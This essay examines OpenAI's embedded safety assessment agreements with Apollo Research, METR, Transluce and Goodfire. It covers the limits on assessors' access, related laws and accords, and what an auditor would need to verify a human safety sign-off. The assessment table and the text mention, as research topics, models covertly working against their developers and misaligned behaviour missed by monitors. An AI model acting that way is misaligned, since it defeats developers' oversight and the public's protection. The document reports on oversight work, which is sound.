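In September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the first four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their staff will work with OpenAI's internal models and systems but will mostly study models and monitors.

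| Firm | What it will examine | Does this cover human review? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Perhaps indirectly, through records of flagged behaviour and interventions in training |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | No |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including what tests and monitors missed | No; a planned second assessment covers monitors |
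| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Not at first; a follow-up may cover how results inform release decisions |

The blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The Transluce follow-up, planned for early 2027, comes closest to checking this. If Transluce learns how evaluation results reach the people who approve a release, it could see whether a bad result ever changes their decision.

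Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes terms that are unusually open for work of this kind. Transluce's staff will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, past transcripts, selected evaluations and safety-case documents. Transluce will publish which requests for further access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full, unredacted report, so the board gets information that management can't filter, as it does from internal audit.

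OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This last restriction seriously limits a study of oversight, because the policies are vaguer about approvals for internal use than for public release.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that nobody had read a certain report before release, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or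 other evidence, such as the file's access log. If OpenAI refused to confirm the claim, Apollo could disclose the refusal. The rule keeps rumours out of Apollo's report, but it also makes access to the logs very important.

Several researchers say this falls well short of what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four firms seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If Apollo is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards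 yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The missing Slack access probably matters more for auditing people than for testing models. Apollo can look for deception in a model's transcripts without reading managers' messages to one another. But an auditor checking whether an executive had decided before the review arrived would want to start with those messages.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees this autumn, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, may also discourage staff from talking. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that their abrupt dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The three have an obvious interest in the dispute, and thezvi reports that the ostensible reason for dismissing them was improper sharing of information with outside collaborators. But even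 if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, an employee who isn't sure what is allowed will tell an assessor less.

### What the laws and the White House Accord add

All of this access depends on the company's consent, though new laws could change that. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits, and California SB 813 centers on independent verification bodies. How much outsiders learn about human review from either will depend on what the auditors examine, since an annual audit could involve only counting signatures or could trace a few of them back to the evidence.

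The EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to make someone responsible for checking that their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that the code lets the company decide whether its own staff or outsiders do the checking. A company could therefore comply without showing an outside auditor any approval records.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But the accord is voluntary. According to ITPro, OpenAI said its four agreements support its commitment under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls".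 If human approvals count as safety controls, the current agreements leave out an important part of those controls.

A court may be able to verify more than any of the assessors. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, the state could seek internal messages and testimony about who approved what. But lawsuits are slow and adversarial, and they normally start after something has gone wrong.

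### Secrecy, payment and paperwork

Companies have good reasons to keep some things from assessors. A detailed description of a security system helps attackers, and each additional person with access to unreleased weights adds to the risk of theft. Some contract terms are more restrictive than these risks require. In sample terms that OpenAI published in November 2025, confidential information includes the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement. An assessor bound by those terms would need OpenAI's permission even to explain the restrictions. The rights that Apollo and Transluce negotiated a year later are a clear improvement.

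OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That makes sense for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit if it were published before it was fixed. It makes less sense for a skipped review, because even if the company improves its procedure before publication, it can't go back and perform the review.

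Paying assessors is a more familiar problem. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, but they follow a common standard and, unlike AI assessors, have a public body that inspects their work.

An assessor that refuses payment still has an incentive to stay on good terms with the company. Transluce is working for free, but its six weeks end in January and the details of its follow-up with OpenAI are not yet final, so it will be writing its conclusions at about the time it needs OpenAI's agreement for the next project. This is no reason to distrust Transluce, which publishes its terms in unusual detail, but it would be better if someone other than OpenAI, such as a regulator or the board committee, chose the assessors and decided whether to invite them back.

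Another objection is that audits take safety staff away from safety work. Gomez and colleagues accept that frequent audits create friction for safety teams as well as developers, and Anthropic's experience with rushed evaluations suggests that the worry is reasonable. The time required depends on the kind of audit. If an auditor examined 20 approvals a year and each took four hours of employees' time, the audit would take 80 hours a year, or two working weeks for one person. Asking every team to document every decision would take far more time and would probably produce a lot of unread paperwork.

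Preparing for outsiders can also reveal problems, as it did with Anthropic's fourth hacking incident.

The case for mandatory access is that voluntary access tends to shrink during negotiation. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed employees, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements to their access after Altman had already promised much more. Pistillo and colleagues also complain that companies choose what to disclose, when to disclose it, and which measures to use. They want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set a minimum reporting standard. Common measures would make companies easier to compare, but a company that reports on itself can still count a signature as a review, so someone outside the company has to be able to check its reports.

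A law that set detailed testing methods now would probably go out of date quickly. It would be safer to start by requiring approval records, because auditors need much the same records whatever the model can do.

### Checking a single sign-off

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the head of safety really reviewed a model before employees began using it. The auditor would need:

1. A complete list of the models in use, taken from the software that runs them. A list of approvals would leave out any model that nobody approved.
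2. The right to choose which model to examine, without telling the company in advance.
3. The version of the policy in force on that day, and the name of anyone who could overrule her.
4. A full release record of the kind described earlier, including the report exactly as she received it.
5. Drafts, comments and messages about the release, including Slack.
6. Private conversations with her and with the people who prepared the report, who should not need permission to talk or risk their jobs by doing so.

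None of this requires a copy of the model's weights, and most of it doesn't require the training code. Secrecy is therefore a weaker reason to refuse access here than for a test of the model itself, although messages and test reports can contain secrets too. Gomez and colleagues describe clean rooms and time-limited access for such material, which would let the auditor read it on the company's premises without taking a copy.

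The published result could be as short as "We examined 20 approvals, and in 17 the approver opened the evidence before signing," which would reveal nothing about how the models work. But Transluce's current terms might prohibit publishing even that sentence if the models were for internal use only. A contract for this kind of audit would need an exception for findings about what people did.
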